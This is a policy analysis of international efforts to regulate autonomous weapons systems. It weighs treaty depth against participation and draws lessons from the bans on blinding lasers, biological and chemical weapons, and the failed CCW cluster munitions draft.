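The expert group's talks have also influenced states. The SIPRI interviewees who saw the talks already affecting national positions also thought they had produced some common understandings of how IHL applies. Blanchard and Goussac infer that military behaviour has "presumably" changed too. This is plausible, but they give no example of an army or weapon, and officials who have spent years in the talks may be inclined to think the talks matter.

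The American directive is a useful check on this finding. The 2012 version predates the talks, so it cannot have come from them. The 2023 revision shows some signs of their influence, since "control" had become a contentious word in Geneva by the time the Pentagon deleted it. If that was the reason, the talks influenced American policy by making the Pentagon more careful to avoid language that other states might use against it, which is not the same as restraining it.

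The September 2026 session was a harder test. The United States' own directive requires technology in AWS to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and its ethical principles call for traceable and reliable AI. American and Russian diplomats nevertheless had much the same qualities removed from the UN text. Xinhua, following the Post, pointed out the resemblance.

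A government can consistently accept a safeguard that it alone interprets and can drop within 90 days, yet refuse to see it in a document that others will quote back to it. The American delegate argued that the text should not present good practice as law. But the UN text was not binding either, and its drafters could have marked those safeguards as good practice. On this evidence, a pivotal state's national policy is a poor predictor of what it will accept in a multilateral text, even a non-binding one.

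### What rivals can see

Restraint by one country might reassure its rivals and make them less eager to race ahead, but only if they believe the restraint is real. Rivals can check a moratorium on nuclear testing because seismographs can detect an explosion on the other side of the world, but nobody can tell from a distance whether a drone's software or its pilot chose the target.

Publishing internal rules can help a little. China's planners can read Directive 3000.09 and judge how much to trust it, but they cannot do the same with the new American targeting doctrine because the latest public edition dates from 2018. American planners likewise cannot learn much from China's vague conditions for accepting a treaty.

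A general promise of human responsibility from a summit in Spain is unlikely to reassure armies that believe Russia has used fully autonomous drones in deadly attacks. TV3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti*, a Lithuanian news story from November 2026, mentions reports of such attacks in Ukraine. The American doctrine gives "our adversaries' own advances in AI" as a reason why full autonomy may become necessary.

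### Stepping stone or substitute?

SIPRI's interviewees broadly agreed that political declarations have little legal effect but can set an agenda, attract support for a norm and help prepare for a treaty, though several warned that governments may not go on to negotiate one. Many also thought that armies may not take a norm seriously without a legal commitment behind it, especially in authoritarian states and places prone to conflict.

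The REAIM summits offer some support for the hopeful view. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started them, sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024, bringing the subject from invitation-only summits to a body of 193 states. But the resolution explicitly excluded AWS to avoid interfering with the Geneva talks, and the summits have not yet led to anything formal on these weapons. SIPRI's report credits the summits with making policymakers more aware of the issues but describes their results as too general to work as norms.

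Selective membership also has drawbacks. Several officials told SIPRI that their governments had stayed out of initiatives outside the UN, with REAIM as the usual example, because they did not want such initiatives to replace the UN. An organiser could accept their absence if a smaller group agreed on stricter rules. But REAIM's hosts kept Russia away from the first two summits and still got vague texts, probably because the United States, China and many others also had to be able to sign them.

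Expert guidance on existing law is another option. Britain proposed such guidance for AWS in 2022, and lawyers have already written manuals on war at sea and in cyberspace. The guidance would not bind governments directly, but military lawyers could use it when they review a weapon, and over time it could contribute to customary law. It also suits states that reject new rules. Some interviewees worried that a manual would reflect only the practice of richer countries, and others worried that few people outside legal circles would read it. The United States proposed something similar, a voluntary code of conduct, in Geneva in 2021, but few delegations were interested.

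## Does wider participation come at the cost of stricter rules?

The Geneva group shortened its text in September 2026 so that Russia and the United States would not block it. That concession reflects a common belief that the more a rule requires of states, the fewer will accept it. Political scientists call this the trade-off between depth and participation. In theory it holds only under certain conditions, and the evidence for it is more mixed than diplomats tend to assume. If it always held, supporters of an AWS treaty would have to choose between a weak text that the pivotal states join and a strong one that they stay out of.

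### Why states keep promises that cost them little

The classic argument comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*. They were answering scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even though violations are rarely punished. They accepted the finding but doubted that it proved much. They imagined a school board member who favours cutting funds for music. She finds about equally few wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has made cuts, and in a rival district, which has not. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose the rules they agree to, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the rules are easy to follow.

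Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two rounds of retaliation, but a treaty that cuts them by more than about 37% can't hold even if the retaliation lasts forever.

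Arms control gives some support to the idea that stricter rules are harder to keep. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level in 1972. The second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The 1922 Washington naval treaty was far more ambitious, and several parties broke it. One Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

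It is hard to tell how much a treaty changes what a state does, because nobody can observe what the state would have done without it. Downs and colleagues face this problem with an apparent counterexample to their theory, the 1991 START agreement, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40% with no provision for punishing violations. The Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards, so they could not say how much of the cut the treaty had caused.

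### How many states have to hold back

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling asked how many states, or people, must restrain themselves before those who do so benefit, even if everyone else carries on as before. In a hypothetical case, each of ten identical states loses 3.5 points if it gives up a weapon, and every state gains one point for each state that gives it up, itself included. If three states give it up, each of them ends up half a point worse off than if none had, but if four do, each ends up half a point better off, so the threshold is four.

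The six states outside do better still, with four points each and no costs. In this made-up case, a group of four is stable. If one member left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other three. They would give up too, and the one that left would lose its half point. A group of ten is unstable, because a member that leaves can count on the other nine to carry on. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, concluded in 1994 that an agreement nobody can enforce will attract many members only if it achieves little more than states would have achieved separately.

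A ton of a given gas does the same damage whoever emits it, so the threshold for a pollution treaty can be a number of states or a share of emissions. Poland's willingness to give up a weapon, by contrast, depends heavily on whether Russia has it and hardly at all on whether Brazil does, so the threshold for AWS is probably a set of particular rivals. This is the best theoretical case for treating some states as pivotal, and it applies most strongly to weapons that give an army a large advantage over an opponent without them. If a weapon has little military use, or is as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, a state may give it up whatever others do.

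### When states can promise different things

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that the trade-off follows from requiring every member to do the same thing, an assumption that people who invoke the trade-off often leave unstated. Suppose eleven states, ranked from strictest to most lenient by how much pollution they would tolerate, vote on a single limit for all. If all eleven take part, the sixth state's preferred limit wins. If only the five strictest take part, the third state's preferred limit wins, so admitting the more reluctant states loosens the limit for everyone.

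Gilligan then lets each state accept its own limit. In his numerical example, four states would each emit one unit without a treaty and a fifth state would emit two, for a total of six. If the four make a treaty without the fifth, total emissions fall to 3.465. If the fifth joins, they fall to 2.182. The reluctant state cuts its emissions by only a third, but three of the others each cut theirs from 0.33 to 0.11, because they will do more in return for its concession. They gain nothing by relaxing their own limits, since the reluctant state wants to keep polluting but doesn't want others to pollute.

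The model rests on a strong assumption of its own. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty for the time being, so no state can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. In his example, the reluctant state would be better off outside if the other four went ahead without it. A major power would be in the same position if treaty supporters left the CCW and negotiated separately.

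Rules on AWS could vary by state. States that already depend on such weapons might get longer to phase them out, as the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines let parties put off some technical requirements for up to nine years. Limits on numbers could differ too, as they did for battleships in 1922. But IHL normally binds all sides equally, and a ban on using AWS to target people would be hard to defend if it exempted the armies best able to do so. Unequal terms would also reward the states that armed first. India, which already worries about a "technology gap", has refused for decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it lets the five states that armed first keep their nuclear weapons. Gilligan's solution of varying obligations by state could therefore work for deadlines, reporting and perhaps numbers, but much less well for the prohibitions that matter most to treaty supporters.

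### An illustration with ten states

The following figures are invented to show what the dispute depends on. Ten states plan to build a total of 100 autonomous weapons systems. Three large states account for 80 and the other seven for 20. A strict treaty cuts its members' planned systems by 90%, but only the seven smaller states join. A weak treaty cuts its members' planned systems by 25%, and all ten states join.

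| Treaty | Members | Cut by members | Cut by non-members | Systems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | All ten | 25 | None | 75 |
| Strict, no effect on non-members | Seven small states | 18 | 0 | 82 |
| Strict, non-members cut 8.75% | Seven small states | 18 | 7 | 75 |
| Strict, one of the large states joins | Eight states | 42 | 0 | 58 |

On these numbers the weak treaty removes more weapons, 25 against 18. The strict one catches up if it also leads the three large states to drop seven of their 80 systems, perhaps because manufacturers lose customers or allies refuse to host the weapons. Call the share that non-members cut *s*. Then the two treaties are equal when

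*s* = (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.9) ÷ 0.8 = 0.0875, or 8.75%.

People who would wait for the major powers and people who would go ahead without them can agree on all the other numbers and still disagree about *s*. *s* could be negative if the large states sold more weapons to fill a gap in the market. If the number of non-members' systems rose by 5%, the strict treaty would remove only 14 systems.

The break-even value of *s* also depends on the three large states' share of planned systems. If they held 95%, *s* would have to be about 22%. If they held half, the strict treaty would remove 45 systems, more than the weak treaty, even if it had no influence on the large states. The spread of cheap drones therefore strengthens the case for a strict treaty among willing states. It also matters how much the weak treaty changes what states would have done anyway. If the large states would have cancelled a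 quarter of their systems to save money, the weak treaty's contribution is five systems, all from the small states.

The example leaves out time. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a theoretical study of climate-type agreements, finds that a coalition can start small and become large. It also finds a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. Counting weapon systems is also crude, because one type may endanger civilians far more than another. The closest real-world evidence on *s* comes from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which several large producers never joined.

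### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

The illustration assumed that the large states would refuse the strict treaty. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested the general claim in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), using 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and compared how many countries had ratified it by 2006, allowing for its subject and how long it had been open.

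| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant effect |
| Enforcement | No significant effect |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance open to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

Specific targets discouraged countries from joining, as the trade-off between participation and strictness predicts, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Assistance more than offset the effect of demanding targets on participation. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, combines targets, monitoring, enforcement and help for poorer countries, and had 164 ratifications.

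Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. It begins after negotiations end, so it misses treaties that failed and demands that negotiators dropped to attract members. It therefore probably understates how much strict rules deter countries from joining. Many enforcement clauses may also be ineffective, and a country has no reason to avoid a treaty because of a clause it does not expect anyone to use. The study records what treaties contain, which *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on trade regimes, calls *de jure* depth, rather than how much members change their behaviour.

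Some of this applies to weapons. An AWS protocol could include monitoring, a disputes procedure and training in weapons reviews, which would probably bring in smaller states without weakening the text much. These provisions are unlikely to win over the United States or Russia, which need no training. The study also counts ratifications, so a major power's absence has the same weight as a small island state's. Bernauer and colleagues repeated the analysis for richer, poorer, larger and smaller countries, with similar results, but a state with a large population is not necessarily pivotal on a particular weapon.

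One of their side tests bears on the CCW. Treaties whose main body decides by unanimity did not attract significantly more ratifications, even though a veto should make a treaty more attractive by ensuring that no member can be outvoted. This is a little evidence against the idea that states will join only where they have a veto, but the test did not examine whether they would negotiate without one.

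### What ratification changes in wartime

Joining a treaty is worth little if armies ignore it in war. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) examines compliance in wars between states, using Morrow and Jo's (2006) data, which run from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of opponents, they recorded how far each side complied in nine areas, including prisoners of war, civilians, aerial bombing, and chemical and biological weapons.

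The main finding is that reciprocity, the tendency of each side to match the other's behaviour, was stronger when both opponents had ratified the relevant treaty. A draft of Morrow's later book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), puts the difference at between 28 and 162%, depending on which other combination of ratifications it is compared with. Reciprocity deters violations, but once one side commits serious ones, the other is more likely to answer in kind.

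Ratification by only one side had less effect than ratification by both. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better than democracies that had not, but about a third of that gap comes from democracies' heavy bombing campaigns, which no treaty specifically covered. For other governments, ratification made little difference unless the enemy had ratified too. Simple tables show almost no link between ratification and compliance. The link appears only after Morrow controls for the subject of the rule and the enemy's conduct, so the result depends more on the statistical model than is ideal.

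Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book, gives the starkest example. About 4% of the western soldiers Germany captured in the Second World War died in its camps, compared with 57% of the Soviet soldiers. Germany and the western powers had ratified the same prisoner-of-war treaty, but the Soviet Union had not. However, Nazi Germany was also fighting a racial war of extermination in the east, so ratification can't come close to explaining the whole difference.

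The finding supports giving priority to major powers' participation in a treaty on autonomous weapons. If Ukraine joined and Russia did not, the treaty would create no reciprocal obligation in the war where these weapons are developing fastest. A treaty between Austria, Brazil and Mexico would not create one in that war either, and those countries are unlikely to fight each other.

The type of weapon matters at least as much. Morrow found the best compliance on chemical and biological weapons and the worst on the treatment of civilians, a gap about as large as the effect of reciprocity between two ratifying states. He argues that this is because a soldier can't use gas unless commanders issue it, whereas any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Expensive AWS resemble gas in this respect, because a ministry buys them and a headquarters decides where they go. Home-made drones don't, because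 a front-line unit that can install new software in a workshop may add autonomy without asking anyone.

Reciprocity also requires each side to notice what the other is doing. Gas causes recognisable injuries, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a weapon is operating autonomously. Armies could still retaliate on suspicion, and a mistaken suspicion could provoke the same response as a real violation.

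Even visible rules can fail if they hurt one side more than the other. Posner points out in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a state may gain by breaking a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, even if the enemy then breaks it too. An outnumbered army whose drones lose their radio links to jamming might see a ban on autonomy as such a rule, and so might a richer army with better software.

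Another reason not to weaken a text just to collect a signature is that, according to Morrow, ratification works partly by signalling to other states that a government means to follow the rule. Chilton concludes that pressing governments into ratifying would make this signal less informative. The same is probably true of reservations, which let a state join a treaty but exempt itself from part of it. Non-democracies that had entered reservations committed slightly more violations than those that had not. Letting Russia opt out of a few paragraphs might therefore increase participation on paper, but mainly show other states which paragraphs Russia intended to ignore.

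Chilton also doubts how far results from wars between states up to 1991 apply today, since most wars are now within states.

### When a treaty names its pivotal states

Every treaty needs a rule for when it takes effect, and that rule decides whose absence can stop it.

| Treaty | What it needed to enter into force | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | Any 20 states | 1995 | 1998 |
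| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption | 1987 | 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 parties, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's emissions | 1997 | 2005 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states on a list | 1996 | Not in force |

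The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, is a clear case of a treaty whose success depends on pivotal states. It takes effect only after ratification by all 44 countries listed in its annex, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia, among others, had insisted that the treaty bind India, Israel and Pakistan, and the list made their ratification necessary without calling them nuclear-armed.

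India objected to being on the list and blocked consensus in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The majority vote bypassed India's veto on adoption, but the text still let India block entry into force.

More than 170 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but they do not include nine of the 44 whose ratification is required for it to enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

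A list of this kind is more demanding than consensus in the CCW, where a decision passes if no state objects. Each of the 44 states has to give active, formal support, usually through a vote in its own parliament, so any one of them can block the decision by doing nothing. States that are waiting can also cite each other's delay to justify their own.

Even so, only three of the 44 states tested nuclear weapons after 1996, and all three had refused to sign. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. North Korea's tests were the only announced nuclear test explosions anywhere between 1999 and the end of 2025.

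That record is encouraging for treaties without full membership, but the test-ban treaty explains only part of it. The five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could maintain its weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, so it was giving up less than a newcomer would. States that wanted to test also had good reason not to sign. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow for the states that have kept to it.

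The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect. States that have signed it have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose while their ratification is pending, and its preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions.

The drawback of the list became clearer in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries, though his energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a small secret test in 2020, which China denied. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspected site only after it enters into force. It has not done so, partly because neither government has ratified it, so neither can use an inspection to settle the accusation.

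The test ban also shows a weakness in Gilligan's model. He reasons that if every state must agree, a holdout gains nothing by refusing, because the others will not cooperate without its consent. But the others had already stopped testing, so the holdouts got most of the benefit while remaining free to test.

For AWS, the CCW's rule for entry into force would be the easiest to meet. A new protocol would need any 20 states, and its supporters could reach that number without a single major power. A rule based on shares of consumption or emissions, as in the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, is easier to meet than a list of required states because one large state can replace another. Kyoto could still take effect after the United States rejected it in 2001 because Russia ratified it three years later. But a share rule requires figures that governments accept, and no government publishes a count of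 its AWS. Negotiators who wanted the pivotal states to join before a treaty took effect would therefore have to name them, which would give those states leverage over its terms.

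## What happened when the main military powers backed weapons rules?

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) backed bans on biological weapons in 1972, chemical weapons in 1993 and blinding lasers in 1995. In 2011, most of the big producers of cluster munitions were ready to accept a protocol restricting them. The table compares the four cases on adoption, strictness, acceptance and conduct.

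| Rule | Adoption | Strictness | Acceptance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Bans the whole category, without inspections | Almost 190 parties | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Bans the whole category, with inspections | 193 parties by 2025 | Declared stocks gone, some serious violations |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Narrow ban on use and transfer | About 110 parties | No confirmed use in war since |
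| CCW draft on cluster munitions, 2011 | No | Ban on old stocks, limits on newer ones | None | Nothing to comply with |

### Blinding lasers

The laser protocol is the closest of these precedents in form because CCW parties adopted it by consensus. A military laser can permanently burn a soldier's retina from up to a kilometre away. According to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995), Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Few governments were interested. Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the talks, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that when Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, most states thought such weapons were science fiction.

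The ICRC held four expert meetings on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. One compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. France asked for a CCW review conference in 1993 to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press persistently to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of one, and only the United States opposed it openly. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

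Eight months later the US government changed its position. In the spring a Chinese company, Norinco, had offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some of them previously unknown. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. After a summer of argument inside the Pentagon, he announced a new policy on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened. A Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, explained that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

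American support shaped the text. The ICRC had proposed a rule that "blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". The protocol instead bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. That wording came largely from the new Pentagon policy. It does not ban lasers aimed at optical equipment, although a beam aimed at binoculars would blind whoever was looking through them. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident might face war crimes charges, so a general ban on using any laser to blind became a duty to take "all feasible precautions". A few states agreed on that wording among themselves and presented it to the others as the only version possible.

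Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, and the idea was dropped. Fifteen states said the result was weaker than they had wished. But Austria secured a ban on transfers, and the ICRC persuaded the Americans to spell out that a weapon is illegal even if blinding is only one of its functions.

The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. The day before, the Pentagon had announced that it was cancelling a rifle-mounted laser programme that it had expected to cost $250 million. The Army had awarded the first production contract little more than a month earlier. Doswald-Beck points out that the laser's official purpose was to counter optical equipment, so the Pentagon gave up a weapon that the protocol's wording arguably allowed. There were signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser too.

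None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was among the first 20 states to ratify the protocol, according to a list reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Those 20 ratifications were enough to bring the protocol into force in July 1998. The United States ratified only in 2009, so for more than 13 years its restraint rested on a national policy.

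The protocol has a very good record. Crootof, a law professor, found in the 2015 commentary *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no party had violated it and no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Some cases are doubtful. In *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, Ratnasabapathy (1995) reported the ICRC's account of an American soldier who lost his sight in 1991 after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. In 2003 North Korea, which is outside the CCW, reportedly aimed a laser at two American helicopters. Lasers that only dazzle remain legal, and armies use them.

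### Was the laser worth having?

Crootof argues that the ban succeeded because states gave up very little. They could still use lasers to aim other weapons, and they could often get the same result by dazzling an enemy for a few minutes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a review of historical attempts to restrict weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) also stress that the ban was too narrow to hamper armies much.

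Lodal's remark about military requirements supports this view, but the American services had not treated the weapon as worthless. By 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had all written requirements for small laser systems. Prototypes went to the Gulf War, though nobody fired them. The weapon was also no more useful in January 1995, when Washington opposed a protocol, than in September, when it supported one. The weapon's low value can explain why Washington gave up little by changing its policy, but not why it did so at that time.

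The most likely causes of the Pentagon's change of policy on blinding lasers are publicity and evidence that other countries would soon have the weapon. Experts at a 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did. Human Rights Watch campaigned for the ban and has an interest in saying that campaigning worked, but the sequence of events fits its account. Campaigners persuaded politicians, who put pressure on the Pentagon, and its change of policy made consensus possible.

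### Biological weapons

The ban on biological weapons is the best example of major powers leading. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy its stocks, citing their "potentially uncontrollable consequences". A six-month review by his National Security Council had concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a U.S. State Department collection of official records, shows that he also decided to support a British draft treaty.

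The Soviet Union at first wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but it dropped this condition in 1971 and negotiated the final wording of the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site verification from the British draft. States signed the convention in April 1972. It could enter into force only once 22 governments had ratified it, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and it did so in 1975.

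Soviet support for the Biological Weapons Convention was both formal and active by the definitions used for AWS, since Moscow had co-written, signed and ratified it. But according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Moscow was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme when it signed. The Soviet and then the Russian government violated the convention for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military facilities and a network of nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on the weapons under civilian cover, including a supposed pharmaceutical enterprise called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat.

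President Yeltsin banned the biological weapons work in April 1992. A headline in the newspaper Izvestiya, listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, read "Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". Outsiders know about the programme mainly because people who had worked in it talked, some of them after defecting. A paper from the US National Defense University notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, so it is still hard to say why Moscow signed the convention. Some former officials have said they assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

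The lack of inspections helped the Soviet Union hide its programme. Other parties could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. They could also accuse it in public, as the United States did over Sverdlovsk, but accusations had lost much of their credibility. Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes a Soviet campaign, begun in 1949 and continued for decades, of false accusations that the United States had used biological weapons, most famously in Korea. Inspectors could have helped other governments tell real accusations from invented ones. Negotiators spent several years on an inspection protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

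There is little evidence that joining the convention restrained the United States either. The US government had renounced the weapons more than two years before anyone signed, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow for the United States and deep for the Soviet Union, which did not comply.

Low military value does not adequately explain why the United States gave up biological weapons and the Soviet Union did not. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that secret American field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a mass scale. According to the review, Nixon wanted poorer countries to believe the weapons were not worth having, because they might otherwise become a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. With thousands of nuclear warheads, the United States had little need of anthrax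 and good reason to keep others from acquiring it. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads and kept its biological weapons, so a weapon's value depends partly on who is judging it.

### Chemical weapons

States banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, but several major powers reserved the right to use it in reply to an attack and kept large stocks for that purpose. A ban on the stocks took much longer. In 1973 an American official drafted a proposal on chemical weapons that Nixon might raise with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, according to the U.S. State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. The two governments did not agree to exchange data on their stocks and let each other's experts visit until 1989.

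In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and cut each side's stocks to 5,000 tonnes. It never entered into force, but it helped the wider negotiations. The United States had wanted to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined a treaty. In May 1991 Bush gave up this condition and the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention the following year, and it opened for signature in January 1993.

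The convention requires members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons and to accept inspectors from the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both superpowers backed its text, but it needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. Hungary's ratification in October 1996 set the date as 29 April 1997, and the US Senate gave its consent five days before that. Senators had been deeply divided, and the deadline helped supporters make their case, because the treaty would take effect regardless and non-members would have no say in running the OPCW and would face limits on trade in some chemicals. Russia ratified in November 1997, after the treaty had entered into force.

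Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, including about 40,000 tonnes in Russia and 28,000 in the United States. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. The United States was the last of the eight to finish, in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline. No other weapons treaty has led major powers to destroy an entire declared category of weapons under international inspection. Some of this destruction would have happened without the treaty, because in 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of the older American stocks while also paying for new ones. But the multilateral treaty went further than the 1990 bilateral agreement, which would have let each side keep 5,000 tonnes.

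Violations since then have involved weapons that governments did not declare or made afterwards. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to disarm it. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine several times. In 2025, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, the OPCW believed there might be more than 100 sites in Syria to examine.

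Russia's support had made the 2013 plan possible, but in late 2017 Russia protected Assad by vetoing the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that was identifying who had carried out attacks. The OPCW's members do not need unanimity, so in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation that task, with Russia voting against.

Western governments say Russia has also violated the convention itself. They accuse it of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018 and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020 with Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret. In Ukraine, the OPCW has found a riot-control gas in samples from the front but has not said who used it. The convention allows police to use such gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. In July 2025 the Dutch defence minister, citing Ukrainian figures, said Russia had carried out about 9,000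 chemical attacks. Russia denies using chemical weapons. Members have voted it off the OPCW's executive council, but it remains a party to the convention.

These violations are serious, but armies could do far more with gas. Scharre and Lamberth note that even the threat of a chemical attack is useful, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. Most armies have given up that advantage, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to the suffering gas causes and the fear that an enemy would respond with gas. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but not against powers that could retaliate, and Assad used it against people who had no chemical weapons.

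### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians decades later. According to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a summary by the campaign group Article 36, the United States reversed its position in 2007 and asked for CCW negotiations on these weapons in reaction to a separate Norwegian initiative to ban them. By the time the CCW parties had a draft in 2011, many of them had joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which came out of the Norwegian initiative.

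The CCW draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones, though states could have delayed compliance for up to 12 years for those that failed its safety requirements. The United States campaigned for the draft, and China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave it at least tacit support, according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*. In *Statement by Ambassador Sujata Mehta*, Mehta (2011) said that India had been ready to join consensus and that the draft would have affected states with "upwards of 85%" of the world's cluster munitions. Pakistan, another producer, objected to the 1980 cut-off as arbitrary.

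On the last day, 25 November, more than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties, led by Norway, Austria and Mexico, said there was no consensus. Human Rights Watch, a leading opponent of the draft, argued in *Cluster Bombs* (2011) that states had never before agreed to an instrument weaker than an existing one on the same subject. Austria's head of disarmament, Alexander Kmentt, said his side was being asked for a "seal of approval for continued use". Opponents also complained that the chair had ignored their amendments for years. They used the consensus rule, as Russia and the United States later did in the AWS talks, but they used it to block a text they thought too weak. The draft might have passed under a majority vote, since about 60 parties did not speak against it.

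Phillip Spector, the head of the American delegation, said the draft would put more than two million American weapons out of use, and Russia estimated that compliance would cost producers billions of dollars. But a diplomat from a state that had joined the 2008 ban doubted that anyone still meant to use weapons more than 30 years old. Observers also noted that American policy already met or exceeded many of the draft's requirements. If so, the draft would mainly have made existing American policy binding.

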